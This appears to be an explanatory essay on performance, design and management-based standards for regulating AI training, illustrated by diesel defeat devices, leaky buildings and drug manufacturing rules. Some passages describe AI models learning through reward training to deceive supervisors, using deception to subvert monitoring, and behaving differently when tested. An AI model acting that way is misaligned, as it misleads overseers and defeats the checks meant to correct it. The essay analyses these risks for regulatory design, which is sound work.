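# Performance standards and design standards for regulating how AI models are trained

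## What is the difference between a performance standard and a design standard?

A performance standard is a legal rule that sets a result and leaves the method to the regulated firm. A design standard sets the method by naming the equipment, technique or procedure that a firm must use or must not use. The idea of legislating for results is very old. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead, 2003) notes that the Code of Hammurabi required a builder to make the walls of a house solid.

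Anyone drafting a law on how companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models faces the same choice. The law could set a design standard, which specifies how the developer must supervise a model while it learns. It could set a performance standard, which requires the finished model to behave in a stated way but leaves the training method to the developer. Or it could require the developer to analyse its own risks, write a plan, follow it and show that it did so, which scholars call management-based regulation. Inspectors would have to check different things under each kind of rule, and with AI some of those things are much easier to observe than others.

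### Two ends of a spectrum

Suppose a regulator worries that plants beside a railway will catch fire or block the driver's view. A rule that vegetation must stay at least three feet from the track is a performance standard. The railway can mow, spray or pull the plants, and the inspector only has to measure the distance. A rule that an operator must build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel is a design standard. The operator may not use another steel even if it would work just as well, and the inspector checks the steel rather than the chance of a leak.

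Few rules are purely one kind or the other. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, summing up a workshop of officials and researchers, describe performance and design standards as the ends of a spectrum, with the firm's discretion varying between them. If the railway rule says only that plants must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, both the railway and the inspector have more room for judgement. A narrow enough performance standard removes the firm's discretion. For example, only one design may meet the specification for a pump. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, told a meeting of US pipeline safety committees that when only one method can currently reach the required end, the firm has no more freedom than under a rule that names the method. The White House budget office thinks it "misleading and inappropriate" to call such a rule a performance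 standard, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. At the opposite extreme, the purest performance standard is "Be safe," according to a saying that an author at the Mercatus Center, a US research centre, often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration.

Many rules mix the two. The US railway regulator requires a design in which parts of a passenger car crumple to absorb a collision, and it also sets how much of the impact the car must absorb in crash tests. Other regulators prescribe a technology but add an equivalency clause, which exempts a firm that can prove it gets the same result another way.

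### Coglianese's four kinds of rule

"Be safe" and "keep plants three feet away" both set results, yet they are very different rules to live under, and a single spectrum does not explain why. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore sorts rules by two questions. Does the rule command a means or an end? And is it narrow, dealing with one contributor to the problem, or broad, dealing with the problem as a whole? (Coglianese's own words for narrow and broad are "micro" and "macro".)

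US car regulation uses both narrow and broad standards. To reduce road deaths, the safety agency issues hundreds of narrow standards on lighting, braking, stability and other features. For fuel economy, it regulates the goal directly by setting an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, and the manufacturer can adjust weight, engines and the mix of models to meet it. The scheme has four cells. The everyday examples here come from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a study by a committee that included Coglianese.

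| | Means: what the firm must do | Ends: what the firm must achieve or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Prescriptive rule, or design standard: install a particular type of valve | Performance standard: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| **Broad** | Management-based rule: analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | General duty backed by liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

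Food safety is the standard example of a management-based rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how US meat processors must chart every stage of production, identify the points where they can control contamination, and set their own limit for each point. They must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. Inspectors can read the plan and take their own samples, but nobody has to approve the plan in advance. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a management-based rule applies when a firm plans, a design standard when it acts, and a performance standard when it produces an output.

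A general duty does not specify the steps a firm must take. The firm faces a penalty if an accident happens, which gives it a reason to work out the steps itself. The National Academies give the example of a wet-floor sign. Building staff put it out because someone might slip and sue, and the result looks much the same as if a regulation had required it.

### How developers train a large model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages of developing an AI model. These stages help show where both kinds of rule could apply.

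The developer first collects text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next piece of text. When it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and many facts but has not been specifically trained to answer helpfully, refuse dangerous requests or report honestly on its own work.

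Alignment training is the part of training where developers try to make the model behave as they intend. They may give it good answers to imitate, but much of the training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Since people can't score every answer used in training, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With AI feedback, another model compares the answers, often using principles the developers have written. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check instead of relying on preferences. They alternate between training and testing until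 they are satisfied with the results.

Training with rewards is only as good as the judgement behind the reward. A person who can tell whether a letter is polite may be unable to tell whether a long computer program hides a flaw, and will then reward a program that only looks right. After many rounds, the model may have learned to produce work that looks right whether or not it is. This is one way a developer can train a model to deceive without meaning to.

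Scalable oversight means methods of supervising a model on work that people cannot easily check unaided. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. In another method, a model critiques an answer before a person scores it. A developer can also split a large task into pieces small enough for people to check.

A law could intervene at five points in this sequence:

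- **Data.** The law could bar some material from the training set, or set conditions for what goes in. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets conditions on the "statistical properties" of the data behind certain AI tools, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give it as an example of a fixed rule.
- **Reward.** It could say which behaviour a developer may reward or penalise.
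- **Supervision.** It could settle who or what judges the model's answers: people with certain qualifications, a second model, a debate.
- **Tests.** It could require a given score on a given test.
- **Release.** It could attach conditions to putting the model into service, such as monitoring and incident reports. The drafter has to decide whether "release" includes use inside the company, because developers also deploy models internally, and a rule about public release would miss those.

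A legislature can use both kinds of standard. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers already combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

### One requirement, written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that a model does not deceive its supervisors, meaning the people or systems that oversee it. A model deceives them if it gives them a false picture of what it has done or is about to do. The draft standards below, including their numbers, are illustrations and do not come from any statute.

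As a design standard, the requirement might read: *During alignment training, the developer shall put at least one answer in twenty through a debate between two models before a human rater scores it.* An inspector would ask for the training logs and code, count the debates, and check a sample to confirm that raters saw the debates before scoring. Whether the developer complied is close to a yes-or-no question, and the inspector can answer it without querying the model. But if debate doesn't work on tasks where lying would be advantageous, the developer can comply in full and still produce a model that lies.

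A performance standard specifies the result that a model must achieve: *On a test that the regulator sets, the model shall give a false account of its actions in fewer than one task in 1,000.* The inspector runs the test or watches someone run it, and confirms that the tested model is the one the developer will release and that the test tasks have not leaked into the training data. How the developer trained the model is otherwise irrelevant. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), an outcome-based rule requires a judgement only about whether the outcome has occurred, but most human activities have no agreed measure of performance.

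Coglianese and Crum also note that an AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, whereas a general-purpose model has no single job to test. To be 95% confident that the true rate of false accounts is below one in 1,000, the inspector would need about 3,000 independent tasks in a row with no false accounts, and the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead distinguish standards that rest on measurement, such as a continuous reading from a smokestack, from standards that rest on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. A deception test before release is partly a prediction, since the legislature cares about what the model does after release.

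The management-based version would read: *The developer shall identify the ways its model could come to deceive its supervisors, write a plan to prevent and detect each of them, carry out the plan, keep records, and revise the plan when a test or an incident shows that it is inadequate.* The inspector compares the plan with the criteria in the rule, then goes through records and interviews staff to see whether the company followed the plan. Checking that the company followed its plan is an ordinary audit, but judging whether the plan was any good takes technical expertise, which the National Academies warn that agencies may lack. Coglianese and Crum suggest that the law could give regulators access to the company's data and training information and require outside auditors.

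The last example is a general duty: *No developer shall operate a model that deceives its supervisors, and a developer that does so is liable for the harm that follows.* Regulators would have nothing to inspect beforehand. After an accident, investigators would have to reconstruct what the model did, what it reported, and whether the difference caused the harm. They would need detailed logs, which the duty does not require anyone to keep. Deception is hard to regulate this way because supervisors do not notice it when it succeeds, so the case may never reach a court.

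How a rule is classified depends on which problem it is meant to address. If the legislature's underlying concern is harm to the public, a flat ban on deception counts as a narrow rule rather than a broad one, because deception is only one of several ways the public can be harmed.

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, already touches on this example. It obliges large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to implement and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. That requirement is management-based. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, these include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test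 designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An official enforcing the reporting rule therefore checks whether a report arrived on time, because the model's deception triggers the duty to report but does not itself breach the rule.

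### What "process-based" can mean

The label "process-based" does not appear in the four cells and is a poor guide to them. Coglianese and Lazer note that other scholars have used it for their category of management-based regulation. A newcomer would more likely take it to mean a design standard. Some professionals also apply "performance-based" to rules that require only a management programme. Coglianese calls the labelling "inconsistent and misleading".

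The word "process" can cover very different rules about the supervision of training. A legislature could fix the method, as in the draft that requires debates. It could set a goal for the process, such as requiring human raters to catch nine in ten of the errors that the regulator has planted among the answers they score. Or it could require only that the developer decide how to check its raters' work, write that down and do it. None of the three rules requires a test of the finished model, but an inspector would count debates under the first, measure a catch rate under the second and read a plan under the third. The second rule is a performance standard, although it applies in the middle of training.

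The EU's AI Act has the same mixture. Article 10 sets fixed conditions on training data, while Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management and lets the company decide much of what that process involves. Both are process rules, but a developer can't tell from that label what evidence to keep.

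## Why do regulators usually prefer to set outcomes, and how can an outcome test fail?

For more than thirty years, US presidents of both parties have told agencies to write performance standards rather than design standards where they can. The main reason is cost. A firm usually knows more than its regulator about its own plant and products, so if the law sets only the result, the firm can look for the cheapest way to reach it. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the regulator can tell whether the firm has reached the result, an assumption that failed twice in twenty years in the diesel industry.

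### The cost argument

In an invented example, two factories each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and a regulator wants each to come down to 60. Factory A is modern and has room for a scrubber, a device that washes the gas out of the smoke, at a cost of $2 million a year. Factory B is old and cramped, so a scrubber there would cost $6 million a year, but it could make the same cut for $3 million by burning cleaner fuel. A design standard that requires scrubbers would cost the two factories $8 million a year in total. A performance standard of 60 tonnes would let B burn cleaner fuel instead, which lowers the total to $5 million for the same reduction in emissions.

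The regulator could get the same saving by ordering a scrubber for A and cleaner fuel for B, but only if it knew both factories' costs. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) points out that agencies have limited information about each firm's conditions. Under a performance standard, the regulator doesn't need that information.

A uniform performance standard still costs more than necessary. Factory A pays $50,000 for each tonne it removes and factory B pays $75,000, so the same total reduction would be cheaper if A removed more and B removed less. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, recommend a pollution tax or tradable permits for such cases, and count both as types of performance standard. Suppose each factory receives permits to emit 60 tonnes, A's scrubber can remove at most 60 tonnes, and the cost per tonne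 stays constant. A then cuts its emissions to 40 tonnes and sells its spare permits for 20 tonnes to B, which emits 80.

| Rule | Factory A's control cost | Factory B's control cost | Total | Tonnes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both install a scrubber | $2.0m | $6.0m | $8.0m | 80 |
| Each emits at most 60 tonnes | $2.0m | $3.0m | $5.0m | 80 |
| Tradable permits for 120 tonnes | $3.0m | $1.5m | $4.5m | 80 |

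Trading makes sense only if a tonne of emissions does the same damage everywhere, and people who live next to B might dispute that.

A performance standard also gives firms a reason to look for cheaper methods. If an engineer at B finds a way to make the same cut for $1 million, B can adopt it at once and keep the $2 million a year it saves. Under the scrubber rule, B would have to install the scrubber anyway. An equivalency clause would help, but Montgomery and colleagues expect less innovation under such a clause than under a true performance standard, because the firm must spend money on a search without knowing whether the agency will accept the result. They add that a rule naming a technology guarantees a market for whoever sells it, which gives sellers a reason to lobby for the rule.

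Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that small firms may find it expensive to search for their own way to meet a performance standard, and would sometimes rather have an official tell them what to do. Governments and trade associations often respond with voluntary codes of practice, which tend to resemble the design standards that the performance standard was meant to replace.

### The US preference for performance standards

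Federal agencies had largely accepted this reasoning by 1980, according to Montgomery and colleagues. In Executive Order 12866, the White House (1993) required agencies, as far as feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". In Circular A-4, its 2003 guide to analysing regulations, the budget office called performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards" because they let firms comply in the most cost-effective way. President Obama repeated the preference for performance objectives in a 2011 order.

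The policy has survived several changes of government. The budget office rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023 but restored the 2003 text in February 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records. President Trump amended the 1993 order in 2025 but kept its clause on performance objectives, as Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* shows. In April 2026 the Department of Transportation included performance objectives among its rulemaking policies, in the Federal Register's *Administrative rulemaking guidance and enforcement procedures*. A document from NIST, the US standards agency, cites a similar provision in trade law, which requires agencies to base standards on performance criteria rather than design criteria "when appropriate".

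Nearly all these texts allow exceptions of that kind, through words such as "feasible" or "appropriate", and agencies still write many design standards. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that design standards may be easier to analyse and enforce, that a statute may call for them, or that businesses that stand to gain may have lobbied for them. They add that officials may worry that a badly drafted performance standard will produce results they can't foresee.

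There is little evidence on whether performance standards work better than less flexible rules. Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared the two for the same problem, using uniform performance standards. At the 2002 workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarised, several participants thought performance standards were better in the vast majority of situations, but conceded that hardly any data supported the claim. The preference for them therefore rests mostly on theory, and a few well-documented failures deserve more weight than they would if there were many comparative studies.

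### Three conditions for a working outcome test

In the factory example, the performance standard saves $3 million only if B really cuts its emissions to 60 tonnes. If B appears to emit 60 tonnes but actually emits 90, part of the saving comes from cutting emissions by less. Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review) that when actual outcomes fall short of the required ones, the savings may come at society's expense. The cost argument holds only if three things are true.

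An outcome test works only if someone can measure the result. A continuous monitor does this well in a single smokestack, but measurement is much harder, as Bennear and Coglianese note, when a limit covers hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes.

The test must also represent real use. The first US airbags met their performance standard and protected many people, but they also killed children and small adults in the front seat in otherwise minor accidents. The required crash test used dummies the size of an average adult man, and manufacturers had designed airbags to deploy at a speed suited to a body that size. The test failed without anyone cheating, because it left out many of the people who would sit in the car. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes.

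Finally, the regulator must be able to catch a failure before it does serious harm. If a factory exceeds its limit for a month, an inspector can find the breach and order a repair. For rare catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, regulators must rely on predictions instead. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead note that an agency may then prescribe in detail how the firm must model the risk, or insist on approving its computer simulation, which takes away much of the firm's freedom.

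### Diesel engines in the laboratory and on the road

Diesel emissions should have been an easy case for regulating by outcome. Instruments can measure exhaust gas accurately, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a legal limit and a standard test for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form harmful ozone.

Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit. AEI, a US think tank, describes two practical technologies for diesel engines. One adds a mixture of urea and water to the exhaust, which breaks the NOx down into harmless gases but requires an extra tank, a pump and a delivery system. The other is a trap that absorbs NOx until it is full, when the system injects diesel fuel to clean it. That fuel doesn't help move the car, so fuel economy and performance suffer. A manufacturer that ran the trap properly only during tests could sell a cheaper system without reducing fuel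 economy or performance on the road.

Truck-engine makers faced a similar temptation in the 1990s. They had to meet the NOx limit in a laboratory test that, according to Coglianese, measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force) and averaged the results. The test simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (1998). But long-distance trucks spend hours at a steady speed on the open road. The EPA alleged that manufacturers had programmed the engines' computers to keep emissions low under test conditions and switch to a fuel-saving mode outside them. According to *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017), this mode improved fuel economy and responsiveness but pushed emissions above the limit.

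EPA discovered the practice and sued in 1998. By then manufacturers had sold 1.3 million of the engines, some as early as 1988. According to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of NOx, and the pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The paper also cites an estimate that the excess was like adding 65 million cars a year to the roads. Six manufacturers agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, or about $64 per engine, which was the largest civil penalty under US environmental law at the time.

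The manufacturers denied that they had broken the law. The rule defined compliance by a test, and their engines passed it. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, mocked EPA for claiming that engines had "defeated" the standards by meeting them exactly on EPA's own test, with electronic controls that EPA had approved. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, put the total value of the settlement at $1 billion and argued that EPA had used a lawsuit to impose new rules without the public comment that rulemaking requires. Caterpillar, an engine manufacturer, helped to fund their work. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a reply to the book that grew out of their argument, maintains that the case was an ordinary enforcement action. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the manufacturers had broken the law.

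The law already partly addressed this problem by banning "defeat devices", meaning equipment or software that weakens emission controls outside the test. This ban is a design standard because it forbids a technique. EPA was regulating by outcome, but it needed a rule about means to stop manufacturers from undermining the test.

Volkswagen broke that ban with software that could detect when a car was being tested. US testers run a car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. The federal regulations, as J. J. Keller reproduces them, specify the urban driving schedule second by second for a little under 23 minutes, and every manufacturer can read it in advance. According to Law & Liberty's *Volkswagen Is Not the Only One with a "Defeater Device"*, Volkswagen's software detected the test from pressure, temperature, engine speed and other readings, then reduced the car's emissions. On the road,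 emissions could exceed 40 times the limit. This kind of test is unreliable for any product that can detect it, including AI models that behave differently when tested.

The deception lasted nearly seven years, and EPA's standard laboratory test did not expose it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of two Volkswagen cars driven on ordinary roads. Their 2014 study found NOx emissions between 5 and 35 times the limit. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned after the scandal broke in 2015, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese called it "shocking" that regulators had taken so long to find the problem.

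The two diesel cases call for different remedies. The makers of the truck engines exploited a gap in the test, which left out long stretches of steady driving. A wider range of test conditions would shrink that gap, but it would not have stopped Volkswagen, whose software could have been written to recognise a longer laboratory test just as easily. Catching that kind of cheating requires measuring the car's emissions in conditions that its software cannot recognise as a test.

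### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A performance standard can fail even when no secret software is involved. New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code, and the result was a crisis that affected up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings, according to Coglianese.

Bennear and Coglianese, drawing on a study of the crisis, attribute it to a gap in the building code. They say the code required durability and stability but not weatherproofing, so builders could comply with cheaper materials that did not keep out the rain. Price competition gave builders a strong reason to use them. Whether the main fault lay in the code's wording or in its enforcement, no check reliably caught the problem in time. Rain gets into a wall slowly, so a new house can look sound when an inspector visits. By the time the rot became obvious, builders had put up thousands more houses in the same way.

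A design standard might have avoided this. If the old way of building a wall keeps rain out, a rule that requires it also protects against dangers its drafters never thought to list. A performance standard protects only against the failures someone has written down and checked for. This is a drawback of letting firms innovate, and it doesn't arise in the factory example, where everybody already knew which pollutant mattered.

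### What better tests achieved

A defender of outcome tests could reply that all these failures were failures of testing, and that regulators can fix a test. The airbag dummies are a good example. EPA also made two substantial changes to its testing after the truck-engine case. In the Federal Register (2000), it addressed the gap in coverage by announcing new test procedures, starting with the 2007 model year, to ensure that engines met the limits across a broad range of operating conditions. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) then required manufacturers to measure the exhaust of heavy diesel vehicles in actual use, with portable equipment, also from the 2007 model year. This made it harder to pass by detecting laboratory conditions.

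The 2005 programme covered only heavy vehicles, so it did not apply to Volkswagen's diesel cars, and the company began to cheat at about the time the programme took effect. EPA already understood the weakness and was applying a remedy to trucks, yet it took a small, privately funded study of two cars to expose the same trick there. This partly supports the reply, since on-road measurement found what years of laboratory testing had missed, but a better test protects the public only where a regulator requires it.

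The repaired truck tests still had gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101*, written while regulators were revising the rules again, explains that when a truck idles for a long time or carries a light load, its emission controls can cool below about 200°C. The catalyst then stops working properly and emissions rise drastically, but the federal test cycle did not include those conditions. The in-use rules also allowed an engine to emit up to 1.5 times its certified level, because no test cycle perfectly matches the road.

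Closing such holes in a test is expensive. Coglianese, quoted by Montgomery and colleagues, describes how EPA added "layer upon layer" of testing requirements over several decades, until manufacturers needed teams of engineers just to understand them. Manufacturers could still choose how to control NOx, so they kept the freedom that the cost argument relies on, but the standard was no longer simple. A regulator that expects a performance standard to be cheap to run should budget for the test as well as the rule, and for people to look for evasion after the product has passed.

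The failure of the diesel emissions test was also unusually easy to correct. An engine produces exhaust on every trip, so anyone with portable equipment can check it on any road. The harm builds up over years, which gives regulators time to find a mistake, although in this case they took so long that people may have died. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, regulators may have no equivalent of a road test. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead suggest that regulators might prefer a design standard in those cases, if existing technology is known to work well.

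## Why does drug law control manufacturing as well as the finished drug?

US law has regulated how companies make drugs, as well as the finished drugs, since 1962, because testing a drug for sterility uses it up. Someone has to open the container and see whether anything grows from the contents, so a manufacturer that tested every bottle of intravenous fluid would have none left to sell. A diesel engine, by contrast, still works after a regulator measures its exhaust. The long history of US drug law makes it one of the best examples of what a rule about process can achieve and what it depends on.

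### Adulterated but not defective

Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* section, a drug is adulterated if it contains filthy or decomposed matter. It is also adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice", even when nobody has found a fault in the drug. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations set the minimum requirements for good manufacturing practice, which covers a drug factory's premises, equipment, ingredients, staff training, written procedures, laboratory tests and records.

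FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* says that this kind of adulteration does not necessarily mean something is wrong with the drug, and that patients should usually keep taking it. Even without direct evidence of a defect, FDA can ask a court to seize the drug or to order the company to stop breaking the rules. It can also bring criminal charges.

### How the rule arose

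The first modern US drug law mainly regulated the finished drug. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibacterial drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to FDA's history of the case, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths, and the American Medical Association's laboratory found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died. Ryan explains in *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* that Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made manufacturers prove that a drug was safe before they sold it.

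A drug that has been proven safe can still harm people if the factory puts something else in the tablet. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company began selling tablets of sulfathiazole, an accepted antibacterial drug, that also contained the sedative phenobarbital. Hundreds of people died or were injured. FDA investigators found poor controls throughout the plant, and the agency later required detailed production controls from every company that made sulfathiazole.

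Congress extended the idea to all drugs in 1962, during the public alarm over thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, its 1978 revision of the rules, recounts the debate. Legislators worried about "uneven and sometimes unacceptable" quality in parts of the industry. Representative Schenck told the House that the aim was to bring every company up to the standards of the better manufacturers, and that the regulations would set a minimum rather than one exclusive way to make a drug. An early version of the bill would have let a company argue in each case about what good practice was, but Congress dropped that version because President Kennedy's officials feared endless litigation.

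### The contaminated fluids of 1970 and 1971

FDA issued its first regulations under the new law in 1963, but they did not prevent the next disaster. In 1970 Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45% of the intravenous fluid sold in the United States, began to phase in a new bottle cap. The old cap contained a disc of red rubber that happened to act against two species of bacteria that grow unusually well in sugar solution. Spilled solution had made both species common in Abbott's factories. *Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products* (Mackel, Maki and colleagues, 1975) traced the resulting infections to the new cap's liner. As the bottles cooled after sterilisation, they drew bacteria into the cap, and the new liner did not kill them.

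The CDC's first report, *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971), counted 150 bloodstream infections and nine deaths in eight hospitals. A note the agency added in 1997 gives later estimates of 2,000 to 8,000 infections. About a tenth of the infected patients in the hospitals investigators studied died during or soon after the infection.

Abbott had replaced a part without knowing everything the old part did, much as New Zealand's builders had done with their walls. Testing the finished bottles might have caught the contamination, but CDC found that the sampling scheme in force at the time would miss 98% of lots in which one bottle in 100 was contaminated.

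Lawsuits did little for the victims. To win in the 1976 trials, a patient had to prove that a particular lot was contaminated and that the fluid they received came from it. Hospitals had seldom recorded lot numbers, so few plaintiffs won. A general duty backed by liability gives a manufacturer little incentive to comply when victims can't trace the harm to its source.

Two FDA officials, Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, began to press manufacturers for evidence that their sterilising processes worked, a practice known as process validation. In 1976 FDA also proposed special manufacturing rules for large bottles of intravenous fluid but never finalised them, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2018). Instead, FDA relied mostly on its general manufacturing rules, which it rewrote in 1978 and made binding.

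### Why a sample misses rare contamination

Suppose one bottle in 1,000 is contaminated and a laboratory tests 20 bottles. Each bottle has a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The laboratory will find the problem about 2% of the time. In general, a sample of *n* units includes at least one bad unit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share that is bad.

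| Share of units contaminated | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | about 300 |
| 13 in 1,825 | 13% | about 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | about 3 million |

The second row uses what CDC eventually found when it tested the fluid in Abbott's bottles. All the figures assume that the laboratory detects every contaminated bottle it opens. This is optimistic because no single culture medium grows every microbe.

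The old sampling scheme did even worse than the top row because it had two steps, and a second step can make a test less likely to catch contamination. If a lot fails only when two consecutive samples of 20 both contain a contaminated bottle, the chance of catching 1% contamination is 18% of 18%, or about 3%.

*Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia (the national compendium of drug standards), says that no more than one in a million units may be non-sterile if the manufacturer sterilises them in their final containers. This is a performance standard, but a company could not practically show that it had met the standard by testing the finished product. To be 95% confident, it would have to open about three million containers and find that all of them were sterile.

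The company can instead calculate how many live spores to expect in each bottle. Suppose a sealed bottle holds 100 heat-resistant bacterial spores, and experiments have shown that each minute at a given temperature kills nine-tenths of those still alive. After two minutes, the bottle holds one live spore on average. After eight minutes, the average is one per million bottles. The company then has to show that every part of every load stayed at that temperature for eight minutes, which it can do with thermometers.

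The calculation depends on measurements of how fast heat kills spores. Some drugs can't survive the heat, so manufacturers use aseptic processing, in which they sterilise the drug and the container separately and put them together in a very clean room. The risk of contamination then comes from people, air and equipment, and no formula can calculate it. Manufacturers estimate it by running the line with nutrient broth in place of the drug and counting the containers in which something grows. If they fill 10,000 containers and nothing grows in any of them, they can be 95% confident only that the contamination rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the target for heat-sterilised drugs. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on aseptic processing describes it as a well-accepted principle that manufacturers should use the method only when sterilising the sealed container is not feasible.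 FDA prefers sterilising the sealed container because the remaining risk is much easier to calculate.

### How a company validates a process

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides validation into three stages. It covers human and animal drugs but excludes medical devices, including those that use machine learning.

During process design, the company works out which conditions affect the product and by how much. It may vary the ingredients, temperature and mixing speed together in planned experiments, mostly at laboratory scale, and use the results to set limits for each. It has to allow for differences between deliveries of an ingredient and between operators. It should record why it chose the limits, since anyone who later changes the process will need to know.

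In **process qualification**, the company first checks that the building and equipment work as designed under loads like those of real production. It then makes full-scale batches under a written protocol that sets the tests and the criteria for passing before the results come in. The usual staff must run the process under normal conditions. This guards against the company making a special effort for the test, as the diesel manufacturers did to pass theirs. The company also takes more samples than it will later. It normally can't sell the drug until this stage has succeeded.

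During continued verification, once the drug is on sale, the company keeps collecting data on ingredients, process conditions and finished batches. It looks for trends because every batch can pass its tests while the average drifts towards the limit. If the company wants to change something, as Abbott did with its caps, it must first record a justification and get approval from its own quality unit. If the change could affect the product, the company may have to return to the earlier stages.

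The FDA expects particularly close control of the manufacturing process when a company can't readily measure a property of the product, such as traces of virus, or when the product is too complex for anyone to define its quality fully. Both descriptions would fit an AI model. But drug companies in this position still measure the effects of the process. For example, they can add a known amount of virus to a small-scale copy of a purification step and measure how much remains afterward.

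### What FDA fixes and what it leaves open

When FDA revised its rules in the 1970s, many companies complained that the draft told them how to do things when it should have said what to achieve. One company objected to a rule that workers must sign records, arguing that a number or initials could identify a person just as well. FDA replied that, with few exceptions, the draft did say what to achieve. It said it had kept specific methods only where it could fully justify them, and it invited companies to petition for alternatives.

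Many of the rules' specific requirements concern how a company checks its own manufacturing. The company must have written procedures, follow them, and record and justify any departure. A quality unit must approve the procedures, and production staff can't simply overrule it. For tasks that depend on human judgement, a second person must check the work. FDA kept this requirement even though some commenters thought it would damage morale. Because of the cost, it didn't require the second person to use a separate instrument. Every batch must meet its specifications, and the sampling plan must give statistical confidence in the result.

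The company decides most of the technical content, including the equipment, the limits and how many batches are enough to validate a process. Many manufacturers came to believe that three batches were required. In *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations*, FDA says that neither its regulations nor its policy sets a minimum, and admits that its own earlier guidance helped to spread this belief. A company now needs a sound reason for whatever number it picks. That reason is harder for inspectors to check than a count of three batches, but it is also harder for companies to produce by rote.

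The same document describes a company whose broth tests kept failing for no apparent reason. Gene sequencing eventually identified a tiny bacterium that had come in with the broth powder and passed through the filter. The company switched to a finer filter. FDA approved of the investigation but said it did not expect other companies to use the finer filter routinely.

In the four-cell table's terms, good manufacturing practice is mainly management-based regulation. It also contains some design standards, such as the second-person check, and some performance standards, such as the specification each batch must meet.

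### What "current" does

Because the law requires "current" good manufacturing practice, the standard can rise without a new statute. FDA warns that equipment that was the best available 10 or 20 years ago may be inadequate today. A company can therefore fall out of compliance by keeping the same practices while its competitors improve. FDA maintains that a practice can be current without being the most common one. FDA wrote a practice into the regulations only if it was feasible, contributed to the quality of the drug and was worth its cost. A drug is adulterated if its manufacturer departs from current good practice, even if no regulation covers the point.

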